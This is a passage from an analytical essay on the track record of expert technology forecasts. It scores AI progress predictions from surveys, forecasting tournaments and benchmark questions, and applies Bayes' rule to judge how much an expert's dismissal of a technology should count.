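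| Luu, on Kurzweil | 59 | 7% right | Wrong |
| Karnofsky, on Asimov | 52 | 44% right | Leaves out near misses |

Kott and Perconti gave one set of forecasts an average score of 0.76, but judged that 89% of them had pointed to a line of research that was still active and making progress. That second test is much too easy, since fusion would also pass it, but it does measure whether research is progressing, which a date-based score misses.

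Mullins and Fye et al. both found that forecasts were as likely to put an event too late as too early. Optimism and pessimism still don't balance out. Mullins measures error as the gap between the predicted date and the actual one, which leaves out the most over-optimistic forecasts, those of things that never happened, such as human hibernation.

Claims about whether a technology is possible have a different bias. One working example refutes the claim that a technology will never work, but no amount of waiting refutes the claim that it will work some day. Sixty years of missed dates have not disproved fusion power, and Fumento himself says they shouldn't count as proof that it is unachievable. So most of the people we can show were wrong about what is possible will be sceptics, even if people who believe in impossible things are far more common. Forecasts with dates are a fairer test, because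 either "within twenty years" or "not within twenty years" can be proved wrong by the time the twenty years are up.

### Whether experts doubt or promise too much

Published technology forecasts are too optimistic more often than they are too pessimistic. More than half of the innovations Kahn and Wiener called very likely had not arrived by 2000, and Kay found far less change outside electronics than the trends of the 1960s suggested. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, in *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, agrees that forecasts are generally far too optimistic, but names mobile phones and computers as exceptions that surprised even some of their inventors. *A brief history of the future of manufacturing*, a 2007 review by Youtie, Shapira and colleagues of fifty years of forecasts about American factories, found errors in both directions. Systems for integrating production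 fell short of expectations in the 1980s, while the internet spread much faster than expected in the 1990s.

Albright, Fye and colleagues, and Kott and Perconti all found that forecasts about computers or information technology were more accurate than other forecasts. Albright thinks this is because falling costs and rising performance were already visible in 1967 and continued for decades. That is some reason to take forecasts based on a steady trend in computing more seriously than forecasts of flying cars. But it doesn't show whether a trend in computing power will produce a particular ability, and Kurzweil's record shows how inaccurate forecasts can be when they assume that it will.

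However, most of these forecasters chose to list things they thought *would* happen. People who expect little change rarely write books like *The Year 2000*. The studies therefore show that predictions of new developments often fail, but they contain very few dismissals for comparison. Kott and Perconti's 81 forecasts include about five denials, such as that armies would not have laser weapons and that networks could not distribute images on the battlefield, but they did not report separate scores for these. They also mention a 1981 study in which experts considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would not occur. Thirty years later, five of the 18 predictions were wrong, so anywhere from zero to five of the nine denials could have been wrong.

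The economist Bryan Caplan has an unusually good record as a sceptic. When Luu wrote, Caplan had won all 23 of his completed public bets, mostly by betting against people who expected something dramatic. In 2008, for example, he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and he won by a month. But Caplan bets only when he thinks the other person is being rash, and few of his bets were about whether a technology would work. Luu also notes that someone using this strategy can never predict a big change until it is already very likely. In January 2023 Caplan bet that no AI would get top marks on his economics exams before 2029, and by March he expected to lose.

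*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) comes closest to providing the missing rate. It compared predictions by Americans with what later happened, and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions that things would stay the same were not significantly more or less accurate than predictions of change. Accuracy had at best a weak connection with general technical expertise and none with expertise in the particular subject. If that is right, it is as much a reason to doubt experts who promise a technology as experts who dismiss one. But predictions that things will stay the same are often mild claims about habits or markets, and Wise's comparison doesn't separate these from stronger claims, such as a physicist declaring that a machine can't work.

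The argument from past mistakes depends on how often a technology arrived after domain experts had confidently ruled it out. To find out, a researcher would have to list the technologies being proposed at some past date, without looking at which ones succeeded, and then collect everything that experts said about each. But many correct dismissals left no record, because the expert made them in conversation or when rejecting a grant application. The researcher would also have to set a deadline for claims that a technology would never arrive, since otherwise nobody could score them as correct, and Bodner's example shows that even 25 years might be too short.

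The researcher would also have to follow the technologies that experts did not dismiss, to see whether dismissed technologies were less likely to arrive. Suppose one in ten dismissed technologies arrived within thirty years. If four in ten of the others arrived in the same period, the experts' doubts would have been useful information, even though one in ten sounds like a poor record when a disaster is at stake. The doubts would have been worthless if only one in ten of the others arrived.

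## How forecasts of AI progress have scored

Nobody kept the records we would need to score the experts who judged aeroplanes and reactors, but surveys on AI have recorded hundreds of experts' answers to the same questions. Enough of the forecast deadlines have now passed to test the claim that AI experts forecast their own field no better than other experts forecast theirs.

### Dates for human-level AI

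In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala published the study of 95 predictions that Brooks cited in 2014. They took the predictions from a collection of 257 about AI that went back to Turing's. Whatever year people were writing in, they most often predicted that human-level AI would arrive 15 to 25 years later. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of laypeople and those that had already failed.

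People still quote Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of expert and lay forecasts, but in 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts found that it rested on a spreadsheet error, and they agreed. Their finding that forecasts tend to cluster 15 to 25 years ahead is sounder. Every forecast made before 2000 that put human-level AI at most 25 years away was too early. But the sample includes only people who chose to publish a date, and someone who thinks AI is two centuries off has little reason to write about it.

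Surveys partly avoid this problem because they also reach researchers who would never have volunteered a date. AI Impacts has asked about two milestones: high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every *task*, and full automation of labour, which covers every *occupation*. Grace and colleagues give the year by which the combined forecast for each reached 50%:

| Survey | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
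|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Nobody can score these dates yet, but we can check how stable they have been. The expected date for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and then by thirteen years in the fourteen months that included the launch of ChatGPT. A well-founded forecast of something four decades away would rarely move so far on one year's news, so the researchers probably had no firm grounds for 2060. Their forecasts of nearer milestones were steadier. For the 32 tasks in both of the later surveys, the expected date became only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it became later.

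The 69-year gap between the two dates forecast in 2023 is odd. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that do every task better should also be able to do every occupation. Slow adoption can't explain the gap, because both questions were only about what would be feasible. Grace and colleagues don't know the explanation, but they list some differences in how the questions were asked. Only the HLMI question asked people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The labour question came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after a request to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone thinking about tasks in general.

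The 2047 figure is far less precise than it looks, partly because the answers depend heavily on the form of the question. In 2023, researchers who were given a probability and asked for a date put a 50% chance on HLMI within 17 years, while the answers of those given a date and asked for a probability implied 34 years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that analysts must also decide how to fit a curve to each person's answers and how to combine the curves.

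### The tournament of 2022

Forecasts with near deadlines are easier to judge. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people spent four months making forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and trying to persuade one another. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 were superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, usually not specialists) and 89 were experts.

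The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, that had answers by 2025. Three of them concerned AI benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, and a fourth was about the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table shows the probability that each group had given to what then happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
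|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score achieved on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability it gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters scored 0.95 and the experts 0.84. Someone who knew nothing and said 50% would have scored 0.25.

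The same surge in language models produced all four outcomes, so it is fairer to say the forecasters missed one large development than four. The experts' figures would imply about one chance in 500 that all four would happen, and the superforecasters' figures about one in 32,000, but only if the outcomes had been independent.

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, but they overestimated it in clean energy. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts were again more optimistic, but this time their optimism made them less accurate. Some of their advantage on AI may therefore have come from general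 optimism about technology rather than from knowing more about AI.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of the educated public. Neither group beat the simple rules of predicting no change or predicting that the current trend will continue. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about rare events that didn't occur or quantities that move slowly, which suits such rules. Predicting no change would have been very inaccurate for the AI benchmarks. The median of the participants' forecasts was a good deal more accurate, but still didn't beat the trend rule.

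The organizers had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose views about long-run danger to trust. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%. But accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with forecasters' estimates of long-run risk. The test was not very sensitive, since only some of the questions were about AI, and accuracy on others, such as the price of hydrogen, is weak evidence of good judgment about superintelligence. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

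An older tournament shows a similar split. In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned questions about AI from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, compared the crowd's forecasts with the true answers on 69 questions. Overall, the forecasts were too high about as often as they were too low, as an unbiased crowd's would be. But this was because two errors cancelled out: the crowd expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Prieto doubts that the overestimates matter much, because some of the computing questions were about supercomputers that hardly anyone uses for AI, and the number of papers in a given half-year depends on conference deadlines.

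### Forecasters who expected rapid progress

The 421 people who answered the 2025 AI Digest survey forecast benchmark results much more accurately. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, had asked its readers and followers to forecast the coming year. The respondents were not typical of AI researchers. According to Epoch AI, a research group that helped analyse the answers, most were early in their careers and half expected HLMI by 2030.

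| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
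| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on two of the five benchmarks and too high on SWE-bench Verified. The only large error was on the hacking benchmark. Some respondents had expected companies to withhold high scores on it, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny.

In the survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 were no better at forecasting than people who expected it later. Some people with long timelines expect AI to do very well on tests but think that tests reveal little about how close HLMI is. The survey's respondents also had to look only one year ahead, whereas forecasters answering the Olympiad question in the 2022 tournament had to look about three years ahead.

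Even this enthusiastic group underestimated revenue by about half. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion would still have given only $19 billion. They also put a 30% chance on OpenAI raising its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high, and OpenAI did raise it. But they expected the public to worry about technology three times as much as it did.

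In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published a story that described AI year by year until 2026. In it, chatbots became popular, investors grew wildly excited, and programmers combined models to carry out longer tasks. Williams (2026), who is sceptical of imminent superintelligence, says in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that the story has held up surprisingly well. Kokotajlo underestimated some developments and overestimated others. He expected AI to match expert players of the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta had a system close to that level in 2022. He also expected AI propaganda and censorship to divide the internet into ideological territories, which has happened far less than he described.

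The story is impressive, but it is one forecast by one person, and we hear about it because it turned out well. It also included no probabilities, so we can't use it to check whether Kokotajlo's confidence is usually about right.

### The expert panel

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began monthly surveys of a larger group. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy. About 60 superforecasters answer the same questions. Few of the panel's forecasts have reached their deadlines, but some have already proved wrong.

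The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that, at the end of 2025, the panel's median expert expected the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, a new OpenAI model reached 33%. One reader pointed out that the set contained only fifteen problems, so the new model had solved five, while the previous best models had each solved one. The reader added that those earlier models had solved three different problems between them, which makes the advance look smaller. The gap on FrontierMath is harder to explain away. Todd, a panel member who expected faster progress than most of the others, forecast 32% for the end of 2026, and AI had reached 94% by September.

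The panel's question about slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 also drew criticism. The institute had announced that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) objected that respondents who expected AI to stagnate had no scenario to choose. Even in the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots could load dishwashers in some homes. These options may have pulled everyone's answers towards faster progress. Bouchard also objected that the question asked what share of panellists would choose each scenario in 2030, which can differ from the probability of that scenario. For example, a pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

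Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the institute's report, replied that respondents only had to choose the closest scenario, so "slow" also covered any slower progress, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. The institute accepted the objection about probabilities and rightly changed its wording. Bouchard's worry about the choices was also reasonable, but the slow scenario now looks less ambitious than it did. In that scenario, AI would rarely find new solutions to difficult problems in 2030, a description that was out of date for mathematics by the autumn of 2026.

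In the spring of 2026 the panel forecast when AGI would arrive, defined as a commercially available system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every office occupation, for at most five times the cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives 2050 as the experts' median date and 2047 as the superforecasters'. Both dates are conditional on most panellists agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, so the experts' answers imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), rising to 50% in the late 2050s.

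That is later than the 2047 date for HLMI in the 2023 survey, although this AGI would be easier to build because it needs no physical skills. The experts and the questions differed, but the comparison is another reason not to treat either date as a measurement. The panel came to expect more from AI during its first nine months. The share of experts who thought the most likely outcome for 2040 was a "technology of the century", comparable to electricity, rose from 38% to 53%, and superforecasters raised their expectations by more than the experts did.

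The same survey asked about METR's measure of task length, which is the time a skilled person would need. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best model could complete tasks of an hour and a half with 80% reliability. Experts and superforecasters expected this to reach about three and a half hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of three hours and six minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos, which was already most of the increase they had expected by year's end.

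The median expert did not expect eight-hour tasks at this reliability until 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028. According to Williams, METR's better-known measure, which requires only 50% reliability, has doubled every three to four months since 2024. If the stricter measure doubled every four months after May, it would have passed eight hours around October 2026. This is an extrapolation, but it shows how much the trend would have to slow for the experts to be right.

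Some doublings in task length are harder than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people between two minutes and half an hour were almost equally hard for AI, so going from three minutes to thirty was much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours. Progress through that easy range was therefore a misleading basis for extrapolation. Beyond half an hour, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length, so this problem doesn't excuse the panel's forecasts for 2026.

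A more important limitation is that a computer can check the answers to these tasks. In November METR extended its tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some of the new tasks required judgement. When asked to design new AI evaluations, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

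### The Millennium Prize problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven famous problems and offered a million dollars for each. By 2025 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. Several groups forecast when AI would solve another:

| Forecaster | What had to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium problem | About 2054 (median) |
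| Metaculus | AI solves one independently and a journal publishes it | December 2035 (median) |
| Expert panel, 2025 | AI solves one or gives substantial help | 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| Dan Mayland, a superforecaster | As for the panel | 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030, 80% by 2040 |

The forecast for 2054 comes from a survey that Todd describes. The one for 2035 comes from Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), which only 17 people had answered. The panel's experts disagreed widely. For 2040, the top quarter gave 81% and the bottom quarter 30% (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

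AI solved the first of these problems on 8 September 2026, when OpenAI's system proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million. The mathematicians who coordinated the agents did not contribute expertise in the subject.

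Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude then proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, on 20 November. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion. The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a proof checker, and the two organizations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day.

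The AI researchers' median date was 28 years too late. Even Todd gave it only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. The mathematician Daniel Litt bet against AI writing a paper good enough for a leading journal. He had conceded by August, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*.

The best forecast came from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and had an obvious motive to exaggerate. Early in 2025 he said his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem, and a rival solved one after about twenty months. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Mayland says his own answer depended most on how seriously he took Hassabis. That probably explains why he gave 40% for 2030 when the median panellist gave 20%.

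The official scores may still favour the sceptics. On the panel's question, a problem counts as solved only when the Clay institute says so, and its rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians. Mayland noticed this and put the chance by 2027 at almost zero, so he will get an excellent score even though AI solved two of the problems in 2026. OpenAI has said it won't seek the prize, and Alpöge released code without a paper, so quite possibly neither solution will count by 2030.

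The institute's prize rules also make it harder to say how wrong the panel was. Some of those who gave a low figure for 2030 may have been thinking about the rules rather than about AI. The rules don't explain low figures for 2040 as well, because that date leaves plenty of time for publication and the two-year wait. They also don't explain the 2054 forecast, because those researchers were asked about solving a problem, not collecting a prize.

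### Promises that came too early

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, or possibly ten. Hospitals kept hiring them, and by 2025 the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the *New York Times* that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. But his advice was about training radiologists, who also talk to patients, advise other doctors and take legal responsibility for diagnoses. Hinton knew more about neural networks than almost anyone, but that knowledge didn't help him predict whether hospitals would still need radiologists.

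Forecasts of self-driving cars failed in a similar way. In 2016 John Zimmer, the president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of its rides within five years. At the end of 2024 they provided 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips, according to the baseline that the panel received. Waymo, Google's sister company, had been selling driverless rides in Phoenix since 2020, so the technology had not failed altogether. But a company with a working car must still build thousands more, satisfy regulators and expand city by city. The panel's median expert now expects self-driving cars to provide 7.3% of trips in 2027. Mayland expects 2.2% because he gives more weight to those obstacles.

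AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks well-known predictions, had settled five by September. Only the prediction of a gold medal at the Olympiad had come true on time. The failures were Hinton's prediction, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei's about AI writing 90% of code. The site picks the most prominent predictions, so one success in five is weak evidence about ordinary forecasts, and it counts a prediction that comes true late as a miss. Even so, the results are evidence against the idea that everyone always underestimates AI.

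### Where the bias lies

Forecasters have mostly underestimated progress on benchmarks and other tasks with checkable answers. This was true in the Metaculus tournament, the 2022 tournament and the expert panel, and among superforecasters, experts and the public. Todd suggests one reason is that scores on a new benchmark often grow by a roughly constant multiple, while people tend to expect them to grow by a constant amount. After a rise from 2% to 4%, people expect the next steps to be equally small, so they expect a score of 10% to rise to 12%, not 20%. Companies can also train models directly on problems whose answers a computer can check, so these abilities tend to improve fastest. The AI Digest survey shows that forecasters can avoid this bias, at least if they follow the field closely and look only a year ahead.

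Forecasts of AI's real-world effects have erred in both directions. Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated revenue. The panel's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that they had passed $100 billion by July. Predictions about radiologists and driverless cars overestimated the pace of change. A customer can start paying for a chatbot in a minute, whereas a hospital that wants to replace its radiologists needs the agreement of regulators, insurers and patients. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now.

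There is much less evidence about the accuracy of long-range forecasts. The early predictions that have failed were all too optimistic, but a prediction of something that hasn't happened yet can only fail in that way. Respondents to more recent surveys have given earlier dates, and the same population that expected HLMI in 2047 gave dates for mathematics that were decades too late, which is some reason to think that 2047 is too late as well. But mathematics was an unusually favourable case, because a computer can check a proof, and HLMI would also have to do surgery, plumbing and everything else that people are paid to do. Changing the wording of the question can also move the answer by seventy years, so it would be a mistake to correct these dates by any fixed amount.

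AI experts are unreliable forecasters of their own field, though in 2022 they did somewhat better on AI than superforecasters, whose general record is excellent. Their recent mistakes about what AI can do have mostly been too sceptical, unlike those of the 1960s. An expert who predicts in 2026 that AI won't be able to do some well-defined, checkable task for many years is making the kind of forecast that has lately failed most often. That record doesn't apply to a prediction that hospitals will still employ radiologists in ten years.

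## How much weight an expert's dismissal deserves

The conclusion of the argument from past mistakes is that the AI experts' dismissal deserves little weight. That could mean the dismissal should slightly lower a listener's estimate of the risk, leave it unchanged, or even raise it. Probability theory gives a way to work out which.

### Bayes' rule

Let T be the claim that a technology arrives by some date, and D the event that an expert dismisses it. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, is:

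P(T | D) / P(not T | D) = [P(T) / P(not T)] × [P(D | T) / P(D | not T)]

The left side is the odds that the technology will arrive, as judged after the dismissal, and the first bracket on the right is the odds before it. The last bracket is the likelihood ratio, which compares how often experts dismiss technologies that later arrive with how often they dismiss technologies that don't.

Suppose a listener starts with a 20% probability, which is odds of 1 to 4. The rates in this table are invented for illustration:

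| Share of arriving technologies that experts dismiss | Share of other technologies that experts dismiss | Likelihood ratio | Probability after a dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 0.67 | 14% |
| 10% | 90% | 0.11 | 3% |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 20% |

The 14% is easier to follow with an example of 100 technologies, 20 of which arrive. Experts dismiss 12 of those 20 and 72 of the other 80. Of the 84 they dismiss, 12 arrive, or 14%. Of the 16 they don't dismiss, eight arrive. Because the experts in this example dismiss so many technologies, a dismissal lowers the probability only from 20% to 14%, while an expert who doesn't dismiss a technology raises it to 50%.

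### What the famous mistakes can show

Newcomb and Rutherford dismissed technologies that later arrived. Cases like theirs are evidence only about P(D | T), the rate at which experts dismiss technologies that are coming. Calculating the likelihood ratio also requires the rate at which experts dismiss technologies that never arrive, and these cases provide no information about it.

A high P(D | T) would still matter, because it limits how far a dismissal can lower the probability that a technology will arrive. If experts dismiss 60% of the technologies that later arrive, the likelihood ratio is at least 0.6, since they can't dismiss more than 100% of the others. Even at that minimum, a dismissal would lower a 20% probability only to 13%. It can bring the probability close to zero only if experts hardly ever dismiss technologies that later arrive. This supports Ord's advice not to bet our lives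 on a dismissal, provided that P(D | T) is high.

The stories can't establish that, because people collected them for being mistakes. In a footnote to *Failures in technology forecasting?*, Aird observes that people looking for expert errors would find about four good examples whether experts were right 99% of the time or 1% of the time. A random sample would be much more informative. If experts were wrong only 1% of the time, the chance that four random dismissals would all be wrong is one in 100 million. Even if experts had dismissed both of the technologies in Kokotajlo's count of surprises, that would show only that P(D | T) is at least 2%, so experts could still be excellent judges.

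If experts dismiss technologies that arrive as often as those that don't, a dismissal is worthless, and the listener should go back to 20%. An expert's poor record would be a sign that the technology is near only if experts dismissed the technologies that arrive *more* often than the others, though people sometimes treat it as a sign anyway. Clarke's first law, taken literally, requires the difference to be extreme. The likelihood ratio would have to be 4 to raise the chance that a scientist who says "impossible" is wrong from 20% to even 50%. Even if scientists dismissed everything that arrives, they could dismiss at most a quarter of what doesn't. Discrediting Brooks or Ng therefore cannot show that AGI is close. Someone who expects it soon needs other evidence, such as what AI systems can already do.

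### Many experts with one reason

When several experts dismiss a technology, the number of separate reasons they have matters more than the number of experts. Suppose ten experts dismiss a technology that a listener gives a 20% chance of working, and each dismissal has a likelihood ratio of 0.67. If the experts reached their views independently, we can multiply the ratios, and the listener's estimate falls to 0.4%. If all ten are repeating one reason, the first expert has already supplied nearly all the evidence, and the estimate should stay near 14%.

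In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky lists the reasons that heads of AI labs typically gave in popular articles for thinking AGI was decades away: they didn't know how to build it with the tools they had, they knew how much painstaking work went into every impressive result, and they saw each day how stupid the systems still were. All three reasons come from working with the same tools, so a second lab head who gives them adds little evidence beyond the first.

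Yudkowsky also thinks such dismissals are weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. He asked people on Twitter how many years back they would have to go before one graduate student with today's tools could do in a week anything the whole research community could do with neural networks at that time. The most common answer was five years. If tools improve that fast, the difficulty of a task today is a poor guide to its difficulty in ten years. Companies also don't pay experts to do easy things, so work at the frontier will feel hard however close AGI is.

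Experts' reasons for dismissing a technology are better evidence over short periods. Yudkowsky accepts that three months before Fermi's reactor ran, Fermi could see how to build it, so he no longer thought nuclear energy was distant. Similarly, if someone inside a leading AI company says that AGI won't arrive within three months, we should take that seriously.

### When an expert's judgement is reliable

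The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree about expertise. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgements are often wrong, while Klein had studied fire commanders whose quick decisions were usually good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough to provide reliable cues, and enough practice, with feedback, for the expert to learn them.

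Nurses in a newborn intensive care unit met both conditions. They could often tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, because they had seen many sick babies and soon found out which ones were infected. People who pick stocks don't meet the first condition, because a share's price already reflects any useful public information. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who often correctly predicted which patients were about to develop typhoid, but he was infecting them himself by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands.

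An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the expert is right. A correct intuition and a lucky guess feel the same, and Kahneman and Klein note that people tend to be overconfident when their evidence is weak but repetitive. Brooks's certainty that malevolent AI was centuries away was therefore little reason to believe him.

Experts can also be skilled at one part of their job and unskilled at another, which Kahneman and Klein call "fractionated expertise". Weather forecasters, for example, are better at predicting temperature than hail. Kahneman and Klein cite a review that counted astronomers and physicists among the professions with real expertise. Newcomb was an astronomer and Rutherford a physicist, but their training in planets and atoms gave them no practice in predicting inventions.

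Building AI meets the two conditions quite well, since an engineer who changes how a model learns can often find out within days whether the change helped. Predicting when AGI will arrive doesn't meet them, because AGI will arrive only once, and until it does nobody can learn whether "2050" was a good answer. Researchers can't learn much from earlier forecasters either. Luke Muehlhauser looked for old forecasts of ten years or more to score, and reported in *How feasible is long range forecasting* that most were too vague and few included a level of confidence. So skill at building AI probably gives little skill at predicting when AGI will arrive. It should help more with forecasts of a year or two, because people can check those often enough to learn from them.

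Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, tested political experts on thousands of forecasts. In a Knowledge at Wharton interview, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, he said that events they were 90% sure of happened about 70% of the time. The University of Pennsylvania's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment* reports that they usually did worse than simple rules that extended past trends. Experts who appeared most in the media tended to do worse than less famous colleagues. Those who relied on one big theory also tended to do worse, especially in long-term forecasts about their own speciality. If AI researchers are equally overconfident, a prediction made with 90% confidence that AGI won't arrive within twenty years may deserve only about 70%. That would raise the chance of AGI in that period from 10% to 30%, but nobody has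 tested AI researchers on enough twenty-year forecasts to know whether they are that overconfident.

Tetlock's later work suggests that Kahneman and Klein went too far when they concluded from his earlier results that long-term political forecasting is "simply impossible". In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would openly become nuclear powers and which borders would change, up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better on nuclear weapons, with an average squared error of 0.034 compared with 0.057 for everyone else. On borders, they did no better than the others (0.097 against 0.092). The study was small, with only 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997.

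One plausible explanation is that a nuclear weapons programme takes many years and leaves signs that a specialist can recognize, while a sudden war may change a border. AGI resembles both, because anyone can see the data centres going up, but the decisive idea may be known only inside one company.

Tetlock and colleagues also tested the suspicion that specialists exaggerate the danger they study. Forecasters overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons, but specialists did so less than non-specialists. This is some reason not to assume that AI safety researchers are exaggerating, though they have much less evidence to work from.

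### "Never" and "not within twenty years"

Suppose a technology has a 1% chance of arriving in any given year. Its chance of arriving is about 18% within twenty years (1 − 0.99²⁰) and 63% within a hundred. An expert who says "not within twenty years" will be right about four times in five, but one who says "not within a hundred years" will be wrong more often than not, and one who says "never" will almost certainly be wrong. Tetlock and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to nuclear war, and note that people tend to underestimate how quickly a small yearly risk adds up. An expert can easily leap from a sensible doubt about the next two decades to the much bolder claim that the technology will never arrive. Etzioni made a similar leap when he added the Fellows who answered "never" to those who answered "in more than 25 years".

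The arithmetic uses the same chance for every year. If a law of nature forbids the technology, the chance is always zero and "never" is correct. So a person who says "never" needs to identify a barrier that no future tool could overcome, such as the conservation of energy, which rules out perpetual motion. The clumsiness of today's robots is useful evidence about the next few years, but it doesn't show that there is a permanent barrier.

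We should also judge "not within twenty years" and "never" differently. A track record can supply both of the rates in Bayes' rule for "not within twenty years", but not for "never", because nobody can ever confirm that a technology will never arrive. For "never", it is better to examine the argument that some barrier makes the technology impossible. If that argument fails, as Lucas's use of Gödel's theorem seems to, the technology may be possible but could still be two hundred years away.

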